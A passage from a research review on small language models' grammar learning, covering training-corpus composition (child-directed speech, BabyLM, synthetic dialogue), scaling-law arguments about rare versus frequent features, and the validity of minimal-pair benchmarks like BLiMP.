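The 20-point gap in favor of synthetic dialogue in the RoBERTa column may be weak evidence about the effect of dialogue, because the format of the text differed too. Each synthetic conversation was a separate training example, padded or cut to 512 tokens, while the other corpora were run together and split into 512-token chunks. The BabyBERTa experiments had already shown that RoBERTa in its standard form does badly on small corpora and improves with changes to the training procedure.

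There is also little sign that speech to children is special compared with other speech. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, trained GPT-2 models on 10 million tokens each of speech to children, conversation between adults, Wikipedia, and a collection of British books, periodicals and news. In their main test, which concerned verbs, a model had to prefer "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" to the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". When the researchers shuffled the words within every training sentence, accuracy fell by 13 points for speech to children, by about the same for adult conversation, by about 14 points for Wikipedia and by 16 for the British written texts. Learning about verbs therefore depended slightly less on word order in both kinds of speech than in the written texts.

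The same models were also scored on the FIT-CLAMS agreement test during training. After one pass over its data, the model trained on speech to children got almost 80% of the verb pairs right but under 60% of the agreement pairs. Agreement continued to lag furthest behind in this model. The models trained on written text caught up soon after the third pass, and the one trained on adult conversation ended in between. Average sentence length follows the same order, at 4.6 words in speech to children, 9.3 in adult conversation and about 20 in the written corpora. Longer sentences give a model more chances to learn which noun a verb agrees with, so sentence length may matter more here than who was being addressed.

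### One child's home at a time

The corpora in these comparisons combine the speech of many families. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, instead trained models on what individual children heard at home. They used BabyView, a set of transcribed recordings from cameras that young children wore in everyday life. For each of 16 children, they drew three samples of 100,000 words. They trained small GPT-2 models with 17.2 million parameters on each sample, using three random seeds, for a total of 144 models.

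Feng and Frank tested each model on unseen recordings from its own child's home and from the homes of the others. They measured the difference in bits per word, where a one-bit advantage means that a model gives the actual words twice the probability on average. Every child's models predicted speech from their own home better, by 0.77 bits on average, or about 1.7 times the probability. The advantage was just as large when they scored only the speech of other people in the home, so the models had not simply learned how one child talks. On recordings made six to twelve months after the training recordings, the advantage was still about 0.46 bits.

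Nearly all of this specialisation was in vocabulary. Words that never occurred in a model's training text made up 6.2% of the test words but accounted for 95% of the advantage. These words include family names, household words and transcription errors, which the researchers did not separate. A 5-gram model, which only counts sequences of up to five words, reproduced most of the pattern. Feng and Frank tested how well each child's model predicted every other child's home, 240 comparisons in total, and the neural and 5-gram results had a correlation of 0.91.

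Grammar scores hardly depended on which child's home the training text came from, as Zorro scores differed little between children compared with the differences between samples and seeds. In another experiment, Feng and Frank took the training text for ten children and removed either the child's own speech or the same amount of speech at random. Prediction got worse by 0.26 bits, but the Zorro score stayed at about 58%.

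They then kept the total at 100,000 words and drew it from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Prediction of a pooled set of unseen recordings improved steadily, by 0.124 bits for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of children, or about 0.36 bits from one child to 18. How closely the mixture's word frequencies matched those of the test set explained this improvement better than the number of children did, so most of the benefit may come from resemblance to the test set. The experiment did not include a home from outside the researchers' data, where diversity might matter more.

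On Zorro, the same change from one child to 18 corresponds to a gain of about 0.6 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 2. At 250,000 words, the estimated gain was about 1.7 points, which was statistically significant under one way of scoring Zorro but not under the main one. There was no effect on BLiMP. Models this small know little grammar, so the experiment could easily miss a benefit that appears with more text.

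A related comparison with more text did find a difference. Feng and Frank compared TinyDialogues conversations written for a two-year-old with a mixture written for children of 2, 5 and 10. At 200,000 and 400,000 words, the mixture scored 1.5 and 2.2 points lower on Zorro. From 3.2 million words upwards, it scored 2.7 to 4.6 points higher. Both sets came from the same generator, so the gain reflects a wider range of conversations rather than a different source.

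### Home recordings against synthetic dialogue

Feng and Frank also compared the home recordings with the dialogues for two-year-olds at each size from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. With between 800,000 and 3.2 million words of training data, a GPT-2 with 91.6 million parameters scored 4.5 points higher on Zorro when trained on the home recordings than on the dialogues. Models trained on synthetic dialogue usually did better on tests of word similarity.

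Over half of the home recordings' lead on Zorro came from one phenomenon, words like "ever", where the gap was 32 points. Most of that gap came from pairs that contrast "only" and "even", such as "Only Bill would ever complain". Differences in how often the words that license "ever" occur did not explain it, and the gap was reversed for the 5-gram model, which scored 14 points higher after training on synthetic dialogue. Scores on this phenomenon also varied widely in the injection experiments, although here the researchers averaged over three samples and three seeds at each size. Training on home recordings also gave higher scores on reflexives, islands and irregular forms, while synthetic dialogue gave higher scores on quantifiers.

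Models also learn some parts of grammar before others, so a small amount of training can raise the average score without improving one of the most basic rules of English. After only 25,000 words of home recordings, the larger model scored 59.4% on Zorro, up from 48.4% before training. It improved by 34 points on pronoun case, 30 on words like "ever" and 26 on the local attractor pairs, but by only 0.1 on subject–verb agreement, which stayed at chance.

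Training settings also matter at this scale. The 5-gram model predicted unseen home recordings better than the larger GPT-2 did until the training text reached between 800,000 and 1.6 million words. With better-tuned settings, GPT-2 overtook it between 400,000 and 800,000 words. Feng and Frank tried eight groups of settings on 20 combinations of corpus, model size and amount of text, and their original settings were never the best. A comparison of corpora under one fixed group of settings can therefore partly measure how well each corpus suits those settings.

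### The BabyLM corpus

The BabyLM challenge began as an attempt to fix the training text and let researchers compete on everything else. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes the first contest, held that year. Entrants could train on 10 million or 100 million words, and a third track allowed 100 million words plus unlimited non-linguistic data, such as images or music. Software that helped with training, such as a parser, also had to learn from text within the word limit.

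The organisers modelled the corpus on what a child hears and reads before adolescence. About 56% was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was intended for children or suitable for them. Speech addressed to children made up only 5%, partly because fewer than 10 million words of it seemed to be available. The organisers later learned of more CHILDES data and changed the mix, as Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*. The table compares the two 100-million-word corpora, in millions of words.

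| Source | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (CHILDES) | 4 | 29 |
| Children's books | 9 | 26 |
| Other books | 9 | 0 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31 | 20 |
| Educational video subtitles | 10 | 0 |
| Conversation between adults | 9 | 9 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 | 15 |
| Ordinary Wikipedia | 10 | 0 |

Child-oriented text rose from 39% to 70% of the total, while speech stayed at a little under 60%. For their study of verbs, Padovani and colleagues removed speaker labels and descriptions of sounds and actions from the CHILDES part of the 2025 corpus, which left only about 15 million of its 29 million tokens.

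The winning BLiMP scores rose only slightly, from 85% to 86% with 100 million words and from 80% to 81% with 10 million. These gains don't isolate the effect of the new mix, because from 2024 entrants could also use their own text.

The 2023 corpus can be roughly compared with ordinary web pages. The organisers' OPT-125M baseline, a causal model trained for 20 epochs on the 98-million-word corpus, scored 75% on BLiMP. Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2, which has almost the same number of parameters, scored 74.8% after 20 epochs on 100 million tokens of web pages. A hundred million tokens is less text than 98 million words, so the web pages did at least as well for their length. The organisers left out test sentences with rare words and the training settings differed, so a gap of a point or two would mean little. But the corpus built to resemble a child's experience gave no visible advantage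 over a random sample of the web.

### Choosing the text and ordering it

Entrants who built their own corpora in 2024 did better than those who didn't. Mueller and colleagues fitted a regression to the average text score, which combines grammar, language understanding and world knowledge. Building a corpus was associated with a gain of 4.8 points, compared with 4.5 for new training objectives and 3.5 for changes to the network's design. Some teams added simpler sentences and shorter words, some chose text that suited the tests, and one used material that explains the rules of a language to second-language learners.

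The regression does not prove that the new text caused the gain. Teams chose their own methods, and scores also rose with the amount of computation, which this regression left out. The measure also covers much more than grammar. Text chosen to suit the tests might help with some tasks but not others.

Ordering the text by difficulty was the most popular approach in both years, but it helped little. The reasoning, which developmental psychologists call starting small, is that learners do better if they meet simple sentences before complex ones, as children do. In 2023, 13 of 31 teams tried some version of it. They ranked sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard they were for another model to predict, or they let the vocabulary grow during training. Most found no consistent improvement. Martinez and colleagues tested many kinds of ordering against careful baselines,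 found no general gain, and won an award for the negative result. In the 2024 regression, ordering was associated with a score 3.6 points lower, just short of statistical significance.

Contextualizer won the 2023 track that allowed extra data. The organisers listed it among the entries that focused on data order, but its main method was to join chunks of text from different contexts into new training samples. It did this 40 times for each chunk, changing the surrounding text but not the words in the chunk. This worked better than 40 ordinary passes over the same samples, and the model scored 86% on BLiMP.

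Huebner and colleagues found that BabyBERTa scored 80.3% when it trained on speech to children and then on simplified news, but 74.3% in the reverse order. They took this as evidence that early exposure to speech provides a foundation for later learning. To check that the benefit did not come from ending on simplified news, they replaced the speech with Wikipedia, and the order then made no difference. However, neither order in that check ended with speech, so the 74.3% score could equally mean that finishing on short, repetitive sentences undoes some of what the model learned before.

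Feng, Goodman and Frank looked for an effect of training order within speech to children, which can be sorted by the child's age. They divided the CHILDES conversations into five age bands and trained GPT-2 ten times on each band before moving to the next. The model scored 75.6% on Zorro with the youngest children first, 77.6% with the oldest first and 76.9% in random order. With TinyDialogues, random order did best. Shuffling the utterances inside each CHILDES conversation lowered the score by about one point, which is no more than the variation between random seeds.

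### Simplified text, synthetic stories and code

The evidence for simplifying text is better than the evidence for ordering it. Newsela's rewritten news gave the best score of the three corpora used to train BabyBERTa. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write stories with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, learned to write fluent stories of their own with almost perfect grammar. This result covers only what a model writes within a narrow domain, so it doesn't show whether the model would reject an ungrammatical sentence such as "There is each book disturbing Margaret".

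Such text may be easy to learn because it is regular, not because it suits young readers. In their study of verbs, Padovani and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, which found that statistical simplicity, measured by the variety of short word sequences, predicts how easily a model learns a text. But text can be too regular. In the comparison with Wikipedia, speech to children had the least variety, and models trained on it learned agreement worst. Haga and colleagues, entrants in the 2024 BabyLM challenge, noticed that parents often rephrase a sentence several times in a row, so they used GPT-4 to write such paraphrases of CHILDES sentences. Changing the share of paraphrases in the training text could raise scores, but with no clear pattern.

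Commercial developers also mix a good deal of computer code into their training data, as Meta did with Llama 3. Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen tested the effect in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). They trained one series of models in which code replaced English, keeping the total the same, and another in which they added code to a fixed amount of English. More code improved arithmetic and tasks with a structured output, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula, but it could lower scores on tasks that depend on syntax or word forms. Where code replaced English, some of that loss may be due to the models having less English to learn from.

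## Why size and frequency can stand in for each other

If a small model fails to learn a construction from web text, a larger model trained on the same text may learn it, and so may the small model if it is trained on more examples. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains both effects with one mechanism. The things a model could learn compete for a limited number of neurons, and the frequent ones usually win.

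### What more text can recover

Their argument starts from a formula for loss, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. Lower loss means better prediction. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted the results with

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model and the corpus, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by having a small model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having a small corpus. More text shrinks only B/D^β, so a small model with unlimited text still has a loss of L₀ + A/N^α.

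Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from the published plots and got L₀ = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Putting some round numbers into their version gives these losses:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 |
| 200 million | 20 billion | 2.80 |
| 200 million | unlimited | 2.44 |
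| 100 million | 20 billion | 2.97 |
| 100 million | unlimited | 2.61 |

The 200-million-parameter model needs roughly 900 billion tokens to match the larger one and overtakes it with more text, but the 100-million-parameter model never catches up. Huang and colleagues call the first gap learnable via data scaling and the second learnable via model scaling. With these constants, a smaller model can catch up only if the larger one has less than about seven times as many parameters. This assumes the larger model divides its computing budget optimally between parameters and tokens.

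The original fit had exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. Huang and colleagues quote higher ones, 0.46 and 0.51, which would move the line to a factor of about four. There is a line whatever the exponents, because the formula gives every network a penalty that text can't remove, so the argument depends on the formula being right. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs stopped at 500 billion tokens, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that general-purpose regression methods fitted those runs better than the formula did. Huang and colleagues treat the formula as motivation, since power laws need not hold forever. Loss is also an average over all text, so the formula can't show which material a small model misses.

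### Ranking features by usefulness

To find out, Huang and colleagues built a toy network that learns many small prediction tasks through one shared layer of N neurons. Each task depends on certain features of the input, and no two tasks share a feature. A feature's strength, λ, is how much of the task's error disappears once the network represents it. A task's frequency, π, is its share of the training examples. The usefulness of a feature is the product:

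u = π × λ

Huang and colleagues proved that keeping the N most useful features and dropping the rest gives the lowest average loss. Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the examples and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 1% and has a single feature of strength 1. The table compares this mixture with one in which the rare task makes up 5%.

| Feature | Strength | Usefulness, rare task at 1% | Usefulness, rare task at 5% |
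|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 1st | 1 | 0.9900 | 0.9500 |
| Common, 4th | 1/16 | 0.0619 | 0.0594 |
| Common, 5th | 1/25 | 0.0396 | 0.0380 |
| Common, 9th | 1/81 | 0.0122 | 0.0117 |
| Common, 10th | 1/100 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| Rare | 1 | 0.0100 (ranks 10th) | 0.0500 (ranks 5th) |

When the rare task makes up 1% of the training data, a network with nine neurons keeps nine common features and never learns the rare task, however long it trains. The rare task needs only one neuron, but dropping the ninth common feature to make room would raise the average loss by 0.0022. The network can learn the rare task if it has a tenth neuron or if the task's share rises to 5%, at which point five neurons are enough.

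A given increase in frequency saves more width when the common task's strengths fall more slowly. If they were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the rare feature would rank about hundredth at 1% and about twentieth at 5%, so the same fivefold increase would save four-fifths of the width instead of half.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on 32 tasks of unequal frequency, and the loss on each task closely matched what the ranking predicted. Training ten times longer did not get the networks to learn the missing tasks. When the tasks also differed in how many features they needed, a simple, rare task could take priority over a more frequent but complicated one.

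### How frequent examples erase rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends, but not how a network learns a task that makes up one example in 400, as the rarest task in one of these experiments did. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron's direction is an angle θ, which is 0 when the neuron serves only the common task and 90 degrees when it serves only the rare one. A rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task, and each common example turns it back. After G common examples, the angle is approximately

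θ_G ≈ θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. With an invented learning rate of 0.01, ten common examples leave 82% of what the rare example taught, and a hundred leave 14%. If the rare task appears only once in several hundred examples, the neuron starts almost from scratch each time. Huang and colleagues call this form of interference an update-and-forget loop.

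A wider network escapes the loop because an example changes a network only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. Once there are enough neurons for the common features, common examples cause small updates, which erase little. In the toy model, the common tasks' combined update has size at most 2√(λ₁δ), where δ is the part of those tasks the network hasn't yet learned and λ₁ is the usefulness of their strongest feature. If δ falls by a factor of 100, this limit falls by a factor of 10.

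Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then giving the network all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. The longer the gap, the less of the rare task the network had learned by the end, even though the number of examples was the same. Narrow networks lost far more than wide ones.

### Tests on language models

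The researchers then trained five models with the design of OLMo, an open model family, at sizes from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. It is hard to count how often a natural task occurs in such text, so they invented two tasks and added examples of them to the text at controlled frequencies.

Both tasks assign a hidden value from 0 to 99 to each of 100 randomly chosen tokens. In the comparison task, a third token shows whether the first has a lower value than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" stands for "true". In modular addition, the third token's value is the sum of the first two with the hundreds dropped, so 70 and 50 give 20. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs to check whether a model had learned the rule or just memorised examples.

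The frequencies ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. On modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies solved the pairs held back from training, and they did so some time after memorising the others. Researchers call this grokking.

In the comparison task, models of every size followed nearly the same path when each batch contained roughly 10 to 100 examples. Models that predicted ordinary text equally well also did about equally well on the injected task, so the larger models were only faster. At one example per batch, or one in 4.2 million tokens, the smaller models left this path one after another, and their loss on the injected task stopped falling. Models learned less from a hundred examples every hundred batches than from one example in every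 batch, though short gaps made almost no difference.

The evidence for interference inside these models is weaker. Huang and colleagues picked the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured whether updates from ordinary text pointed in the direction that would most improve the task. A value of 0 means that ordinary text doesn't affect the task. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02, and the 20-million-parameter model averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. A positive value would, if anything, mean that ordinary text helped, but the researchers interpret it as random collisions. So ordinary text disturbs these neurons more in the small model, but the measurement doesn't directly show that it erases the task.

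Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. They call their account incomplete, because what a network can represent and how much it learns from each example also matter. The OLMo runs were too short to rule out that the small models would eventually have learned the rare tasks.

A rival account of scaling challenges the assumption that each feature takes up one neuron's worth of space. Real networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), when features are densely packed, loss falls as a power of the width almost regardless of how frequent the features are. Extra width would then make all the features a little clearer instead of letting the model represent rarer ones in order of frequency,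 so frequency would be a less direct substitute for size. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), measurements of real models fit the superposition account but do not show what makes their loss fall.

### Does the mechanism apply to grammar?

The injected tasks were unrelated to the rest of the text, but grammatical constructions share structure, so a model can learn part of a rare one from similar, more common ones and may need fewer examples. The smallest amount that Renduchintala and Bhatia tried was enough for "It's herself who Karen criticized", although such a sentence appeared only about once every 25 training steps. The same amount did not help with "Each book is there disturbing Margaret", on which the model scored ten points below the baseline. The frequency a model needs therefore varies a great deal between constructions.

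Grammatical patterns can also contradict one another, whereas the tasks in the toy model only compete for space. Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied such a case in *Natural Ungrokking*. After "Sue cried because", a model should give "she" a higher probability than "he", but "he" is more common overall. Their 11.5-million-parameter model, trained on web text, chose "she" in 94% of such tests by step 925. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training data had not changed and the model still handled "Tom cried because" perfectly. The fall resembles the decline in GPT-2's score on fronted reflexives during its 10 billion tokens of training.

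The same rule appeared early in training in every public model that Li and Sreedhar tested, including several sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. It then collapsed in the smaller Pythia models, most severely in the smallest, but survived in those with at least 410 million parameters. Here larger size preserved the rule, as higher frequency might have done, which Huang and colleagues' account predicts. However, "Sue cried because he" is grammatical if "he" refers to someone else, so this tests a strong preference rather than grammaticality.

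Frequency also mattered. The 11.5-million-parameter model kept the rule in all nine runs on *TinyStories*, where "she" often follows a girl's name, and in none of the runs on web text. Training on more distinct text from the same source, from 1.5 to about 30 or 40 tokens per parameter, never changed whether the model kept the rule. The two corpora differ in many other ways, so Li and Sreedhar also edited the evidence for a clearly grammatical rule, the choice between "a" and "an". In *TinyStories*, "an" appears before a vowel 23 times as often as "a" does. The researchers changed some of these cases of "an" to "a" and trained new models.

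| Correct uses for each wrong one | Average score on the rule |
|---|---|
| 23.4 | 96% |
| 0.92 | 67% |
| 0.47 | 49% |
| 0.32 | 29% |
| 0.11 | 13% |
| 0 | 0% |

Three unrelated abilities stayed at their original level throughout. Each edit replaced a correct example with a wrong one, so the table shows the effect of the balance between correct and wrong examples, not of frequency alone. The rule did not survive when the evidence was about even, contrary to Li and Sreedhar's prediction. Their theory of where the threshold lies also failed its tests, so nobody can yet calculate how many examples a given rule needs.

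The strongest evidence that raising the frequency alone isn't enough comes from an attempt to restore a lost rule. Li and Sreedhar added passages to the web corpus in which "she" followed girls' names, at up to three times the rate that had sustained the rule in *TinyStories*. None of these models recovered the rule. Concentrating the passages before the point of collapse didn't help either. One model reached 100% while the passages lasted but lost the rule when they stopped.

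The added passages used only 24 names, none of which appeared in the test, so a model could learn the right pronoun for each name without learning anything about other names. If so, the extra text made 24 small facts more frequent, but not the rule. Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, a theory of how children learn rules, suggests the same distinction. It holds that a rule covering N items can have at most N/ln N exceptions, or about 22 for 100 items. By this account, learners benefit from meeting more different items, and repeating the same ones adds nothing. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) examines the principle in language models. Misra and Mahowald's finding that varied examples teach a construction better is consistent with it.

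### Memorising first, generalising later

Huang and colleagues argue that a network has to remember individual rare examples long enough to find what they have in common. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn grammar in this order, remembering examples before generalizing from them. They trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, and divided BLiMP pairs by whether the phrase that decides the answer had appeared word for word in that text. On five sets of pairs, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner when the phrase had appeared than when it had not. But phrases that occur in a corpus also tend to contain more common words, and the comparison did not rule that out as the reason.

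Common words make grammar easier. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, found that the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 chose the right sentence in 89% of relative-clause pairs with common words and 41% of those with rare ones. They then attached a store of training examples. For each prediction, the system looked up the 16 most similar contexts and gave extra probability to the words that had followed them. The score on rare words rose to 70%, and the stored examples helped most when they had the same structure as the test sentence. A separate memory can therefore supply some of what the model fails to retain from training, although this doesn't prove that interference caused the loss.

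Rarity can also delay learning without preventing it. Questions inside a larger sentence ("I wonder what she saw") are about 15 times as common as sentences like "What she saw was a fox". *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal mechanism for the more common type settled earlier in training, but that both types ended up using the same mechanism.

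### What each substitute costs

If the mechanism holds at least roughly for grammar, a developer can get a model to learn a rare construction by enlarging the model or by adding examples of it. Adding more text from the same source doesn't change the ranking of features, though it helps a model that hasn't yet learned everything it has room for. Enlarging the model takes far more computation than adding a million tokens of chosen text. In the OLMo models, doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the parameter count from 1.3 billion to 4.7 billion, and computation per token grows roughly in proportion.

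But changing the mix only reassigns a network's existing neurons, whereas enlarging the network adds more. In the worked example, when the rare task rises from 1% to 5% of the examples, a nine-neuron network learns it but loses the ninth feature of the common task. More is lost when there are many rare tasks. Suppose there are ten, each with one feature of strength 1 and each making up 1% of the examples, with the common task making up the other 90%. A network needs 19 neurons to learn all ten rare tasks. Raising each of them to 5% cuts the common task's share from 90% to 50%. The network then still needs 13 neurons, and only three of them go to the common task, instead of nine.

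Whether model size or frequency matters more therefore depends on the starting point. If a small model fails on a few known constructions, adding well-chosen text is probably more efficient than enlarging the model. This becomes less attractive as the number of failures grows, because raising the share of some constructions in the training data lowers the share of others. Developers can also add examples of a construction only after noticing that the model gets it wrong, whereas a larger model can pick up rare patterns that nobody has thought to test.

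## Do minimal-pair scores measure grammar?

Almost all the evidence in this dispute comes from minimal-pair tests, in which a model passes an item by giving the acceptable sentence of a pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one. A model that has learned the rule may still fail because the acceptable sentence expresses something people rarely write, and a model that hasn't learned it may pass because that sentence contains a familiar string of words.

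### Probability, acceptability and grammaticality

A sentence's probability is how likely it is to occur, its acceptability is how natural it sounds to speakers, and its grammaticality is whether the rules of the language allow it. Noam Chomsky separated probability from grammaticality in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence was extremely improbable when he wrote it, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical, unlike "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Acceptability also differs from grammaticality, since people rate long, complicated sentences lower than short ones even when both follow every rule, and an implausible meaning can also lower the rating.

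BLiMP mixes grammaticality, acceptability and probability. Its labels come from linguists' rules, its human scores record which sentence people found more acceptable, and its model scores come from probabilities. The linguist Roni Katzir has argued that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. If so, it is unclear why giving the grammatical sentence a higher probability should count as knowledge of grammar.

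### When a pair is informative

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer this objection by modelling how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, usually grammatically but occasionally with an error. The probability of a sentence is then a sum over all the messages the writer could have had in mind, with and without errors:

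P(sentence) = Σ P(message) × P(error or not | message) × P(sentence | message, error or not)

They assume that each message has one grammatical wording, that errors are rare, and that an error usually produces something close to the intended sentence. The sum then reduces to two approximations:

P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(its message)

P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ (ε/K) × P(nearby messages)

Here ε is the small chance of an error and K is the number of different errors the writer could make. The nearby messages are those whose correct wording is one error away from the ungrammatical sentence.

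The more often people write about the moon emerging, the more probable both "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" become. Comparing the two sentences therefore cancels out how common the message is and leaves only how improbable the error is, even for messages that almost nobody would want to express. But this works only if the ungrammatical sentence looks like an attempt at the grammatical one with a single error, and if no much more common message is one error away from the ungrammatical sentence. GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", probably because people write about one moon far more often than about several.

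Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on a shared message. This correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning. Differences in probability also correlated with differences in the ratings people had given each sentence on its own. This second correlation was weaker for loosely matched pairs in English, but not clearly so in a Chinese collection of about 200 pairs.

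Evelina Leivada and colleagues had objected that people can judge a sentence without seeing another one beside it. If probability reflected grammaticality, they argued, some threshold should separate the grammatical sentences from the rest. No such threshold can exist for raw probability, because grammatical sentences can be of any length, so infinitely many of them are less probable than any given ungrammatical one. Hu and colleagues also pooled the English sentences, ignoring the pairs, and tried formulas that correct for length or word frequency. Even with the best formula, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. The same models got about 80% of the intact pairs right, so matching the sentences improved only a little on the best formula.

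### How people score on the hardest pairs

To validate BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues paid American native speakers of English to choose the more acceptable sentence in five pairs from each paradigm, with 20 people judging each pair. The majority choice matched BLiMP's label 96.4% of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6%.

Models are usually compared with the lower figure, 88.6%, but they can exceed it. Individuals misread sentences and click the wrong one, whereas a model that followed the linguists' rules exactly would score 100%. Graichen and colleagues found that the best model matched or beat the individual human score in 7 of the 11 categories they compared. The choice of benchmark also affects how fast progress seems to slow. The step from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B closed a larger share of the remaining gap to 88.6% than training GPT-2 on a hundred times more text did, but each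 step closed about 25% of the remaining gap to 96.4%.

The table shows the nine paradigms on which Renduchintala and Bhatia found GPT-2 scoring below 50% after training on 100 million tokens. The human scores are based on individual choices. The 5-gram model uses counts of word sequences in 3.1 billion tokens of news text, and OpenAI's GPT-2 is the version with 774 million parameters. All scores are percentages.

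| Acceptable sentence of the pair | People | 5-gram | OpenAI's GPT-2 | GPT-2, 100M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes | 72 | 30 | 85 | 21 |
| Each book is there disturbing Margaret | 76 | 62 | 24 | 23 |
| Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore | 75 | 20 | 56 | 24 |
| Should Monica ever grin? | 98 | 1 | 67 | 31 |
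| It's herself who Karen criticized | 78 | 40 | 37 | 37 |
| Who did Anna's helping Tom surprise? | 61 | 61 | 35 | 40 |
| David would cure what snake? | 91 | 96 | 77 | 45 |
| What lights could Spain sell and Andrea discover? | 90 | 32 | 42 | 47 |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves | 86 | 58 | 100 | 49 |

People average 81% on these nine paradigms, about eight points below their overall score. They scored below 80% on only ten of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, and five of those ten are in this table, so some of the difficulty is common to people and models. The other four gave people little trouble, so the models' failures there are stronger evidence of a weakness specific to models. Each human score is based on about 100 judgements and could be off by several points. People also judged only five of the 1,000 pairs in each paradigm, which may not represent the rest.

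### A pair that a competent model could fail

One minimal pair sets the acceptable sentence "Each book is there disturbing Margaret" against the unacceptable "There is each book disturbing Margaret". The unacceptable sentence is one word away from "There is a book disturbing Margaret", which people are much more likely to write than the acceptable sentence. Suppose, for illustration, that this ordinary sentence is 100,000 times as probable as the acceptable one, and that writers who intend it mistakenly write "each" instead of "a" once in 10,000 times. The unacceptable sentence is then ten times as probable as the acceptable one. A model that perfectly captured both English grammar and what people write would therefore give the unacceptable sentence the higher probability and fail the pair.

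GPT-2's near-perfect score on the other paradigm for the same rule, with pairs like "There aren't many lights darkening" and "There aren't all lights darkening", doesn't show that it knows the rule. The 5-gram model scored 91% on these pairs, so counting short sequences such as "there aren't all" is enough to get most of them right. A model can also know the rule and still fail the harder paradigm.

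Other pairs in the table have similar faults. "Monica should ever grin" is one letter away from "Monica should never grin", a normal sentence. "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen" differ in who did the criticising, so they don't convey the same message.

Only the reflexive changes in the pair about the actresses, so the low score is harder to attribute to the item. The pair's paradigm is also the only one that targeted injection failed to improve. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 100% on it, so a model with that general design can succeed. However, that model had about six times as many parameters, and Warstadt and colleagues estimated its training text at 8 billion tokens.

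### Word frequency and length

A model can also prefer a sentence because its words are common. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but a model could reasonably give it the higher probability because "he" is so much more common than "Cordelia". BLiMP avoids such contrasts by keeping the two sentences nearly identical.

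One correction compares each word's probability in context with its probability in general, and then averages over the N words of the sentence:

score = (1/N) × Σ [log p(word | preceding words) − log p(word)]

The subtraction removes any advantage a word has only because it is common. *BLiMP-RO*, a 2026 test set for Romanian, cites several studies in which adjusting for length and frequency changed minimal-pair results.

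This correction would probably do little to fix the failures in the table. In seven of the nine paradigms, the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, apart from capital letters and punctuation. Their lengths and word frequencies are almost equal, so the formula subtracts nearly the same amount from each. Models must prefer the wrong sentence in these pairs because of word order, either because of the grammar or because one order expresses a more common message.

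### Odd sentences and doubtful labels

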